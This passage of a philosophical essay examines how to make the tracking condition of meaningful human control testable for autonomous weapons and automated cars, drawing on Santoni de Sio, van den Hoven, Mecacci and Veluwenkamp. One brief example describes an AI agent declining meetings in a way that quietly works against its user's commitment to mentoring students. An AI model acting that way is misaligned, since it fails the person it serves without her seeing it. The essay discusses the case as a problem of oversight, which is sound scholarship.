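# Whose reasons should an autonomous system respond to? Making the tracking condition of meaningful human control testable

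## The tracking condition and what it leaves open

People have meaningful human control over an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that selects its own targets, when their control keeps them morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and medical software. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, an influential philosophical account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and recognize that they are answerable for it. They leave open which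 people and which reasons are relevant for tracking.

### How the demand arose

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase into the debate in April 2013. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and held that such an attack could be legal. Article 36 replied that some person always sets some parameters of a mission, so a bare promise of "human control" excludes very little. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. This would require the people who plan and carry out the attack to have adequate information about the target area, why an object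 has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and execute the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

The phrase appealed partly because of a worry about accountability. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) described a weapon that obeys the laws of war when it works properly, but malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and deployed it, but no one chose that target, and perhaps no one is responsible for the error. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against tying control to direct perception.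 A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide, yet they considered the pilot to have meaningful control. They also feared that without a clear definition the phrase would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread without an agreed definition. In 2014, UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* recorded that speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could no longer tell whether they meant control over attacks, over a weapon's critical functions or over whole weapon systems. UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* still found no agreement on what makes control meaningful,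 even among those who wanted to require it.

States are negotiating over human control of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a group of governmental experts (GGE) prepares the text. The December 2025 wording in the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats this phrase and the older "meaningful human control" as alternatives, arguing that the description of the control matters more than the term. In November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

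### Why a person "in the loop" is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that keeping a person "in the loop", so that the system cannot act, or cannot act for long, without them, is not enough to keep control. The person may influence some parts of the process but not others that matter more morally. They may lack the information or the options to do anything except press the button. They may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the machine can do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that people often have to supervise systems whose pace and scale far exceed human capabilities.

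Naming someone as the responsible person by law does not help either. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a machine's supervisor has none of these, blaming them is unfair, and a court will find it hard to convict. The result is a responsibility gap, in which the system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. In a much-discussed possible example, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Kozlovski lists the parties people have named as responsible: the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver on board, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber itself. Each seems partly responsible, yet perhaps none had the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps really occur. The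 account of meaningful human control does not depend on the answer, since its purpose is to get people to design systems with clear lines of responsibility from the start.

A person at the controls may not be necessary either. Some scholars of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda disagreed, arguing that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller can be far from the effects in space and time, but not that existing procedures will be adequate for any future weapon, because a commander who follows every procedure may still misjudge what the weapon can do.

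### Guidance control, from one mind to a system

If neither presence nor closeness makes control meaningful, something else about the relation between people and system must do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for it in the philosophy of free will, particularly in a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, which means it holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This suits the purpose because a compatibilist can accept that people answer for decisions they hand to a machine. Someone who holds the rival, libertarian view, that responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the chain of causes, may think that nobody answers for such decisions.

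Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to the action is moderately reason-responsive and is the person's own. A "mechanism" is the process by which the person comes to act, such as ordinary deliberation.

Reason-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees a person in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He recognises that he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors. The mechanism that produces his behaviour does not respond to the reason he recognises. To establish whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one has to ask what it would do if the reasons were different. This question is about a disposition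 the mechanism actually has, so the theory does not require that the person could have brought about those other circumstances.

Requiring the mechanism to be the person's own excludes brainwashing, indoctrination and similar manipulation, where behaviour may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They do this by recognising, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for the toss and cannot later blame the coin for the result.

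Fischer and Ravizza had in mind the workings of a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory by drawing on a view from cognitive science that human thinking includes notebooks, instruments and other artefacts as well as the brain. If that is right, an autonomous weapon or car can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and we can ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether somebody has made it their own. "System" then covers the device together with the people, infrastructure and rules around it. An example in one of their footnotes shows how much this matters. A cockpit gauge always reads ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. They observe that the same gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew who know of the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

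### Tracking facts and reasons

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but counterexamples had cast doubt on that definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt one of them. You are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leave to get a coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final between the same two players. You come back, see Federer serve at match point, switch off and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and justified, but you did not know that he was the champion.

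Nozick's explanation is that the belief was not connected to the fact in the right way. Besides being true and being held, a belief must satisfy two conditionals to count as knowledge:

- if the proposition were false, the person would not believe it;
- if the proposition were true, the person would believe it.

The Wimbledon belief fails the condition about falsity, since you would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost. Both conditionals are subjunctive, meaning they concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. An ordinary "if–then" statement is weaker, because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. A long record of correct results therefore does not establish tracking unless one also knows what would have happened if things had been different.

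An image classifier can label animals correctly without tracking them. Engineers train one on photographs of wolves and huskies, and it labels new photographs correctly. But in the training photographs, most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier's output turns out to depend on the snow. It labels a husky in snow "wolf", and by the same logic it should label a wolf on grass "husky". To track the animal, it would have to label wolves "wolf", and not huskies, across a wide variety of backgrounds. As long as snow and wolves go together, the score alone can't distinguish a classifier that tracks the animal from one that depends on the snow.

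In that example, everyone agrees that the animal is the property that ought to make the difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to moral reasons, where agreement is harder to reach. They require the system to track the relevant facts, such as whether there are children at the target, so that it would register them if they were there and would not if they were not. It must also track the relevant moral reasons of the people who use it and put them into effect, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A weapon that always detects children but fires regardless meets the first requirement and fails the second, because it does not respond to the reason to spare them. If a weapon's software implements the commander's reasons perfectly but its sensors mistake children for soldiers, it fails on the facts and so, in the end, on the reasons too.

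The tracking condition requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effect. The system does not need any moral understanding of its own. It need not be infallible either, though people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Improving the device is only one way to meet the condition. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control if the road network keeps them apart from it, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes.

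Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. With a complex system, different people may have the two kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person then has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap.

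### Whose reasons, which reasons, how much responsiveness

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, there is little need to ask whose reasons a mechanism should respond to, because the mechanism belongs to the one person who acts. When the mechanism includes a manufacturer, a passenger, a road authority and a legislature, the question has several possible answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not settle it, since the definition explicitly requires only that the reasons be those of human agents. A system can therefore satisfy the tracking condition without always tracking its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others along the chain, such as designers, programmers or legislators. They say the verdict on any given system depends on which agents' reasons it should track, what counts as a relevant moral reason, and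 how much responsiveness is sufficient.

In a hypothetical case, an automated car is in the inside lane of a motorway as a lorry comes down the slip road to join. The written rules give the car priority, but by custom drivers ease off to let joining vehicles in. In dry weather the car does so too, because its makers programmed it to follow this custom in countries where drivers do. In heavy rain the software turns this behaviour off, so the car holds its speed and gives way only where the written rules require it. The passenger is late for a train and would prefer the car never to ease off.

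| Whose reasons? | Which reasons? | How much responsiveness? | Does the car track them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | The written rules on priority | In all weathers | Yes |
| Legislators | The aim behind the rules, that traffic should join smoothly | In all weathers | No: in rain it leaves the lorry driver to brake |
| Other road users | The custom of making room | In dry weather | Yes |
| Other road users | The custom of making room | In all weathers | No |
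| The passenger | Her wish to catch the train | Whenever she is in a hurry | No: it eases off whether she is late or not |

The car behaves the same way throughout the table. Two assessors could agree on every detail of what the car did and would have done, and still reach opposite verdicts.

For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated driving system should always comply with all the traffic rules set by the public authority, sometimes with some of the unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, and possibly not with an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of the rules. That gives the passenger's hurry low priority. It is not enough to choose between the other rows, because that choice depends on when "sometimes" applies and which conventions are among the "some".

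Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not regard this as an oversight. In their view, deciding whose reasons and which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow, a moral question that a definition of control cannot answer by itself. People who accept the tracking condition can therefore still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about the norms. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that nobody can fix the relevant reasons and agents a priori, and that one has to look at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances of use in each case.

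There is a good argument for leaving the norms open, because the right answers differ between uses. A car need not comply with the laws of armed conflict, and a robot in a hospital should arguably respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a shop. A single list of reasons for all systems would be wrong for nearly all of them. Leaving the norms open also keeps control separate from moral goodness. A system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. On this account, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

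The argument shows that the answers must vary with the case, but it gives no method for finding them in a particular case, which is the difficulty for anyone who has to build or approve a system. The authors wanted an account that engineers could turn into requirements. They say the first step is to identify the relevant people, the relevant reasons and the level of responsiveness that each situation calls for, but they do not describe how to do this. An inspector who has to certify the motorway car cannot write a test until someone has chosen a row of the table, and if the manufacturer chooses, it can pick a row on which its car passes. An engineer also needs that choice to be made, because a car that follows the written rules and a car that makes room in all weathers need different software. Kozlovski calls the question of whose and which reasons to track, and what to do when they conflict,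 a primary challenge in achieving the tracking condition. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), which looks at the field from transport engineering, finds that the concept still lacks sufficiently explicit guidelines for use in practice and that interpretations of it appear to have moved further apart.

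## Ranking reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour

The inspector of the motorway car needs a way to rank the passenger's hurry, the local custom and the written rules. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Their example is the dual-mode vehicle, a car that a person can drive or switch to an automated mode, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. They worry that if "relevant" stays vague, engineers will choose arbitrarily whose reasons to build in. They say a theory of control cannot remove the moral choices but should at least provide an objective framework for identifying and prioritising different people's reasons.

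They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria, which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree, rather than as necessary conditions, which it either meets or does not. A designer can then ask whether one version of a car tracks the relevant reasons better than another, and can aim for more tracking. Like the original account, this leaves open how much tracking is needed for people to remain responsible.

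### Michon's three driving tasks

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from John Michon's 1985 model of driving, which traffic psychologists and engineers already use. The model divides driving into three tasks. Strategic planning covers the whole trip, such as the drive home. Tactical manoeuvring covers actions such as overtaking, and operational control covers steering, braking and accelerating. The higher tasks coordinate and constrain the lower ones. For example, the plan to go home limits which exit the driver takes, and the exit limits how she steers.

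Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this to define control. A system is under an agent's control to the extent that its behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and the agent loses control when the system no longer responds to any of them. This definition fits partly automated cars well, because one can describe the software as taking over the lower tasks while the driver keeps the strategic one.

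However, they find this notion too weak. A passenger who types in an address and falls asleep would count as in control as long as the car heads for that address, even if she has no idea how it deals with cyclists on the way. This is a safety problem because the car may act differently from how she would have decided. The notion also applies equally to software and people, since driving software has operational control whenever the car does what the software computes. Only people can be morally or legally responsible, so an account that treats the two alike can leave a responsibility gap.

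Michon's model also covers only one driver, whereas the tracking condition admits the reasons of designers, road authorities and legislators as well. A car often responds to their reasons indirectly, through physical objects. When it stops at a red light, it responds to the light, which is there because a road authority wanted traffic to stop. This is how Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reconcile a condition about human reasons with the need for cars to respond to signs and signals.

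### Reasons near to an action and far from it

To extend Michon's levels beyond the driver, they turn to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three cases. A person can do something intentionally, such as open a door. She can do it with a further intention, as when she enters a flat in order to steal. She can also intend to do something later, such as go to the cinema tonight, without having done anything yet. Intentions can therefore coincide with an action, accompany it or come before it.

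Anscombe also held that intentions mainly serve to make sense of behaviour, while physical explanations are better at identifying its causes. This distinction is useful for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio because a law may well explain why a car braked, even though the legislator did not physically make it brake.

Michael Bratman's work on plans added more detail. In Alfred Mele's summary, proximal intentions are about what to do now and distal intentions are about what to do later. Distal intentions are usually parts of larger plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with each other. Distal intentions control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent, and dispose people to look for ways to carry them out and to keep their other intentions consistent. For example, someone who plans to be home by eight looks for a suitable route, turns down an invitation for half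 past seven, and does not reconsider the plan at every junction.

Joseph Raz suggested in 1975 that rules and norms can also be reasons for action, since they coordinate more immediate intentions much as plans do. On this view, the reasons behind a driver's behaviour can include those she shares with others or those a legislature has laid down.

Donald Davidson called this last idea the "accordion effect". One can explain the same action by a narrow or a broad set of reasons, as one squeezes or stretches an accordion. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that steers right. The driver intends to leave the motorway, and also to go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these intentions explain the movement, so even with a single driver there is no one reason that the car ought to track.

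### The proximity scale

Philosophers of action used these ideas to relate a person's reasons to that person's own behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use them to relate people's reasons to the behaviour of a system that includes both people and machines. They place the reasons on a "proximity scale". Intentions to steer or brake are at the near end, plans are further away, and norms and values are furthest away, beyond anything in Michon's model. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides the scale into four classes:

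| Class of reason | Example | Michon's task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Steer right | Operational control | Driver |
| Tactical | Overtake | Tactical manoeuvring | Driver |
| Strategic | Go home | Strategic planning | Driver or passenger |
| Moral | Respect traffic regulations | None | Legislators, society |

Proximity has two components, time and complexity. A distal reason is usually further in time from the behaviour it explains. It is also more complex, because it can be broken down into simpler reasons and affects the behaviour only through them. For example, going home involves taking a certain road, and taking that road involves braking, steering right at the crossroads and accelerating again. The most proximal reasons usually cannot be broken down any further.

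A person with a distal reason need not have all the simpler ones. A train passenger plans to reach a town at a certain time but has no intentions about the train's speed or track. Someone who only wants her car to take her home may not care which route it takes. A distal reason leaves many courses of action open, so a system that tracks such a reason can decide a great deal for itself.

Only the relative position of the reasons matters. Suppose an operator on Earth intends to steer a rover on Mars away from a crater, and the rover turns about 14 minutes later. When a person steers by hand, the intention and the movement practically coincide, but here even the most proximal intention comes well before the behaviour. It is still more proximal than the operator's week-old plan to explore the area, because the delay adds the same 14 minutes to the time between each reason and the behaviour.

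The scale is continuous, and designers can divide it into as many classes as they need. Classes are useful because they help designers identify who typically holds each kind of reason. Drivers and other users tend to have reasons close to the behaviour, while governments express more distant reasons through laws that constrain everyone's plans. Once designers know who holds a reason, they can ask what it would take for the system to be under that person's control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) treats it as a matter of design whether a driving system responds mainly to the driver's proximal reasons or to the distal reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation.

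In a later paper, *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) explain that "influence" here depends both on causal connection and on how directly a reason explains the behaviour. A software designer may have very little causal connection with a particular manoeuvre and still share control over it, if the car reliably behaves in line with her reasons. Mecacci and colleagues call proximity an abstract and "fairly normative" unit of measurement, so two assessors with the same data could place a reason differently.

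### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road in front of it. The sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and the driver died in the collision. Autopilot was a level 2 system on the 0 to 5 scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities, and that the driver had not been monitoring it properly despite several warnings.

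Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had discussed the crash in terms of tracing, asking whether the driver understood the car's limits and his own. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask about tracking, and the car did well when judged by the driver's proximal intentions. Such a car steers right whenever a competent driver intends to steer right, and she regains direct control whenever she touches the wheel or the pedals. They say the car would have stopped in time if the driver had braked in time.

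They think that would settle the matter for an old car without automation, but not for a level 2 car, because the driver's reasons conflicted and the car could not detect the conflict. He wanted to leave the driving to the car, as he showed by not touching the controls for a long time, but he also wanted to arrive safely. The car failed to respond to the second, distal intention. It did not detect the lorry, and before that it had not detected that the driver was in no position to intervene. It therefore did not adopt another strategy when he ignored the warnings, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane. The driver had stopped carrying out his general intention himself, and the car did not always carry it out for him, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call a control gap.

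One could describe the failure to see a lorry as an ordinary defect, without any theory of reasons. The scale is more useful for explaining the failure to respond to an inattentive driver. A designer who considers only commands has nothing to respond to when the driver gives none, but the driver's plan still provides a reason to make the car stop.

Relying on the driver to keep the plan in mind is also a poor alternative, because partial automation makes some of the driver's work harder. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted the behaviours expected of a newly licensed European driver. Between fully manual driving and level 2, the number of skills fell from 128 to 114, but behaviours for unfamiliar situations rose from 65 to 81. These figures are rough because the literature was thin and they filled some of the gaps by inference.

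Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. A car needs better automation to follow a person's plan as reliably as it now follows her foot on the brake. If that automation makes the car more responsive to the relevant human reasons, people have more meaningful control over it even though they do less of the driving. TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems* reports a similar hypothesis from the university's research project on automated driving, that more automation does not necessarily entail less human control.

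They objected that Michon's view would count a passenger with nothing but a destination as being in control. They can still allow a passenger to be in control through her plan alone because they add further requirements. The car must also respond to her other relevant reasons, such as arriving safely, and to other people's reasons, and someone must satisfy the tracing criterion. These requirements concern the system and the people behind it, not how busy the passenger is. Automation that merely gets her to the address faster, by passing closer to cyclists, would therefore not give anyone more meaningful control.

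The same mismatch can arise in software that plans and acts by itself for long periods. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting for her, it has a good local reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. This pattern goes against her commitment to mentoring students, though the conflict isn't visible in any single refusal. A human assistant could learn of that commitment from colleagues or in conversation, but Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs to be told of it explicitly before it starts.

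### A two-rule algorithm

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch how a highly automated car could use the scale to decide what to do. They admit that the technology is imaginary, though "quite imaginable". Their algorithm has two rules:

1. Rule out a reason when a more distal one conflicts with it, and only then.
2. Of the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

Rule 1 gives plans priority over momentary intentions, and laws priority over plans. Rule 2 leaves people as much direct influence as rule 1 permits, so a car does not ignore a harmless wish just because it is a wish. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say this policy seems to favour safety over individual freedom and flexibility. They illustrate the policy with two stories.

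Lucy is driving home at night in dense fog. She is a little afraid of technology, so she drives the car herself. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves round a wreck in her lane. She then pulls over to see what has happened. The car lets her drive by hand because that intention doesn't conflict with any more distal reason. Her intention to carry straight on, which she has only because she is unaware of the wreck, conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely, so Rule 1 blocks it and the car swerves. The car lets her pull over because that intention doesn't conflict with a more distal reason either.

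John reaches the same place with his car on autopilot. The car drives slowly round the wreck and starts to pull over. He knows he ought to stop and help but does not feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, stops with its hazard lights on and makes an emergency call. A voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help. John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home both conflict with the legal duty to rescue. According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, this duty takes priority over both because it is more general than his plan and further away in time.

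The rules also decide the case of the motorway car that stops making room for joining lorries when it rains. The passenger's wish to keep up speed conflicts with the custom of making room. A custom is a shared norm and therefore more distal than her plan to catch a train, so rule 1 blocks her wish. The custom does not conflict with the written rules, which permit the car to go first but do not oblige it to. If easing off is safe in the rain, the car should ease off in all weathers, and the inspector can fail a car that does not.

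Applying the rules, though, requires knowing when two reasons conflict. Well before Lucy reaches the wreck, her wish to drive by hand in dense fog arguably conflicts with her plan to get home safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the greater safety of automated driving becomes relevant only if some agent has a more distal reason that conflicts with hers, for example a government that has banned manual driving as unsafe. But Lucy's own plan to get home safely is a more distal reason than her wish to drive by hand. Whether the two conflict depends on how much extra risk counts as a conflict, and the algorithm contains no threshold.

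A change of mind causes a similar difficulty. A woman on her way to work decides to stop for coffee, although this will make her late. Her plan to arrive on time is more distal, so a car following rule 1 would hold her to it. A defender of the rule could answer that she has given up the plan, so it is no longer one of her reasons. That seems right, but the car then has to distinguish a driver who has revised her plan from one who, like Lucy, is about to defeat it by mistake, when all either driver does is turn the wheel.

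### Two distal reasons in conflict

In both stories the conflicting reasons are at clearly different distances from the system's behaviour, but in other cases they are not. Suppose an automated car is waiting in a narrow street when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car can let the ambulance pass only by turning into a side street. National law requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles, but the city has closed the side street to cars as part of a new plan to make the centre safe for pedestrians. Neither the law nor the plan mentions an exception, and the passenger does not mind either way.

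If the two norms are equally distal, rule 1 allows both, and rule 2 can't break the tie because neither is more proximal. Breaking it requires a difference in distance, but time and complexity give opposite rankings. The national law is more distal in time because it is decades old. The city's plan is recent but more distal in complexity, because it combines street closures, speed limits and new crossings, whereas making way for a siren is a single instruction. The car turns into the side street if time counts for more, but if complexity does, it stays where it is and the ambulance waits. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say how to weigh time against complexity.

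Going further up the scale does not help, because the same value, the protection of life, supports both the law and the city's plan. Most people would probably decide by asking how ill the patient is, whether anyone is walking in the side street, or whether national law overrides a city's regulations. These questions are about what is at stake and who has authority, not about how close a reason is to the car's behaviour. The rules also do not address reasons that have no common measure.

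Rule 1 also has a smaller gap, which is easier to repair. Suppose a delivery company requires its vans to take the coast road, but the road authority has closed that road after a flood. A driver steers for the valley road rather than the hill road. His intention conflicts with the company's policy, which is more distal, so rule 1 blocks his intention even though the closure already blocks the policy. The van could still reach its destination, but the driver's choice between the two open roads would have no effect. We can repair the rule by starting with the most distal reason and discarding each blocked reason before checking the next. The closure then eliminates the company's policy, so the policy no longer blocks the driver's choice.

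### Distance and priority

There are good arguments for giving distal reasons priority. Within one person's plans, a distal reason can correct a mistake. Lucy would not have driven straight on if she had known about the wreck, so the car did what she wanted when it overrode her steering. Laws coordinate many people and have democratic backing. Mecacci and colleagues warn that a manufacturer who programs cars to bend traffic rules because human drivers do takes over a decision that belongs to the legislature.

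But Lucy's case does not justify what happens to John. Her steering was a means to her own plan, which is why the plan could justify correcting it. John's journey home, however, competes with the duty to rescue, and that duty comes from outside his plans. If the car is right to stop him, this is because somebody may be hurt and the law has authority over him, and both would be true even if the duty had existed for only an hour.

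Suppose instead that the law forbids stopping on this road for any reason, and that John wants to help. His intention to brake conflicts with the ban, which is more distal, so his car drives past the wreck. The driver's momentary intention and the standing law are as far from the car's behaviour as they were in the original story, but the driver it overrules is now in the right instead of in the wrong.

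A defender of the algorithm could reply that values lie at the far end of the scale, so the value of saving lives blocks the ban. This works as long as the society's values are sound. But a prejudice against a minority can also be old, general and widely shared, which makes it far more distal than one driver's refusal to act on it. This problem is close to Veluwenkamp's objection in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that tracking requires good reasons, not just whatever moves people. Baum and colleagues point out that both proximal and distal reasons can be mere motives or good reasons, so the distinction cannot be used to test whether a reason is good.

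Mecacci and colleagues themselves accept that a driver is sometimes right to break the law, for example by swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. They set three conditions: no legal alternative is reasonably available, the violation is no more serious than the risk requires, and the driver is able and willing to explain it to a public institution afterwards. These are sensible, but a car could not check any of them by comparing distances on the scale.

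### The authors' replies

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their two rules as an example, and say that other algorithms could implement other policies. A policy that gave priority to some proximal reasons would leave users more freedom. The later paper by Mecacci and colleagues uses a different rule for a zebra crossing, with four levels. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are at the bottom, followed by vehicle users, vehicle designers and the road authority. The system responds to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the cars stop, and a driver who refuses to stop loses control of his car. If a pedestrian blocks the road just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the vehicle users, who may sound the horn or steer carefully round him. They still may not hit him, because the designers and the road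 authority require safety.

This reply shows that the scale does not commit anyone to obeying the law at all costs. But the reply does not help with the ambulance case, because the zebra-crossing rule also depends on the higher-level reasons being compatible with each other.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also consider the objection that a machine would need to understand meanings to recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. They answer that the device doesn't have to respond to reasons by itself, as long as the system as a whole does. A speed bump outside a school makes traffic respond to the reason to protect children, although neither the bump nor the car recognises that reason. Mecacci and colleagues likewise say that clever physical constraints could achieve a lot without human-level AI.

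The answer is convincing for conflicts that designers can foresee but less so for others, since the same bump also slows down an ambulance. John's car had to infer that there had been an accident, that someone might need help and that John did not intend to give any. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial parts of such a system would have to detect when somebody stops responding to other people's reasons, but leave how to do this to further research.

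As for John, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not necessarily campaigning for cars that force people to help. Their general claim is only that a vehicle under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and to some distal reasons of other people in society, as moral and legal norms reflect them. Which of these reasons it should track is a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. The zebra crossing case required a normative decision because pedestrians and vehicle users are about equally close to what happens there, so proximity could not rank them. Mecacci and colleagues put the pedestrians first because they are more vulnerable.

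## Tracking good reasons rather than people's motives

If John's car was right to stop him from driving past the wreck, it was right because somebody might be hurt, which counts in favour of stopping whether or not John wants to. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system under meaningful human control has to track considerations of this sort, not people's wants or intentions. He thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" can mean what moves a person to act or what really counts in favour of the action. He also argues that once we resolve the ambiguity, tracking may no longer show who is responsible for what a system does.

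### Motives and good reasons

A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. If you ask a driver why she is turning left, she will tell you her motivating reason. A normative reason is, in the philosopher Tim Scanlon's words, a "consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. To find out whether there is a normative reason to turn left, you would look at the map instead of asking the driver.

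Veluwenkamp takes motivating reasons and normative reasons to be different kinds of thing. On Donald Davidson's influential account, a motivating reason is a mental state made up of a belief and a desire. Most philosophers think that normative reasons are facts. For example, the fact that your grandmother is ill is a reason for you to visit her in hospital. When people make no mistakes, their motivating reasons correspond to normative ones. Someone who plays padel because she believes it is healthy acts for a good reason if she is right.

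His main example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason to take it, and she even has a normative reason to leave it at home.

According to Veluwenkamp, Alida can go wrong in two ways. She can be mistaken about the weather, or she can make a "normative mistake", which he describes as failing to realise that coming rain is a reason to take an umbrella. He says that either mistake leaves her with a motivating reason but no normative one. This is right about the weather, but the normative mistake he describes has the opposite result. If it is going to rain and Alida does not see why that matters, she has a normative reason that does not motivate her. For a normative mistake to leave her with only a motivating reason, she would have to treat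 something as a reason that isn't one. She might, for instance, take the umbrella to ward off bad luck because it is Friday the thirteenth.

Normative mistakes are harder for a designer to deal with than factual ones. The tracking condition already requires a system to respond to the relevant facts, so a car that detects a wreck can correct a driver who has not seen it. Better sensors would not correct a manager who rejects job applicants for their ethnicity, since he may have every fact about them right. Software that followed his motives would discriminate as he does.

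Kozlovski also points out that a person either acted for a motivating reason or did not, whereas normative reasons vary in strength and people typically weigh them against each other. A system that tracks normative reasons therefore has to respond to their balance, which requires more than a list of them.

### How researchers have used the word "reason"

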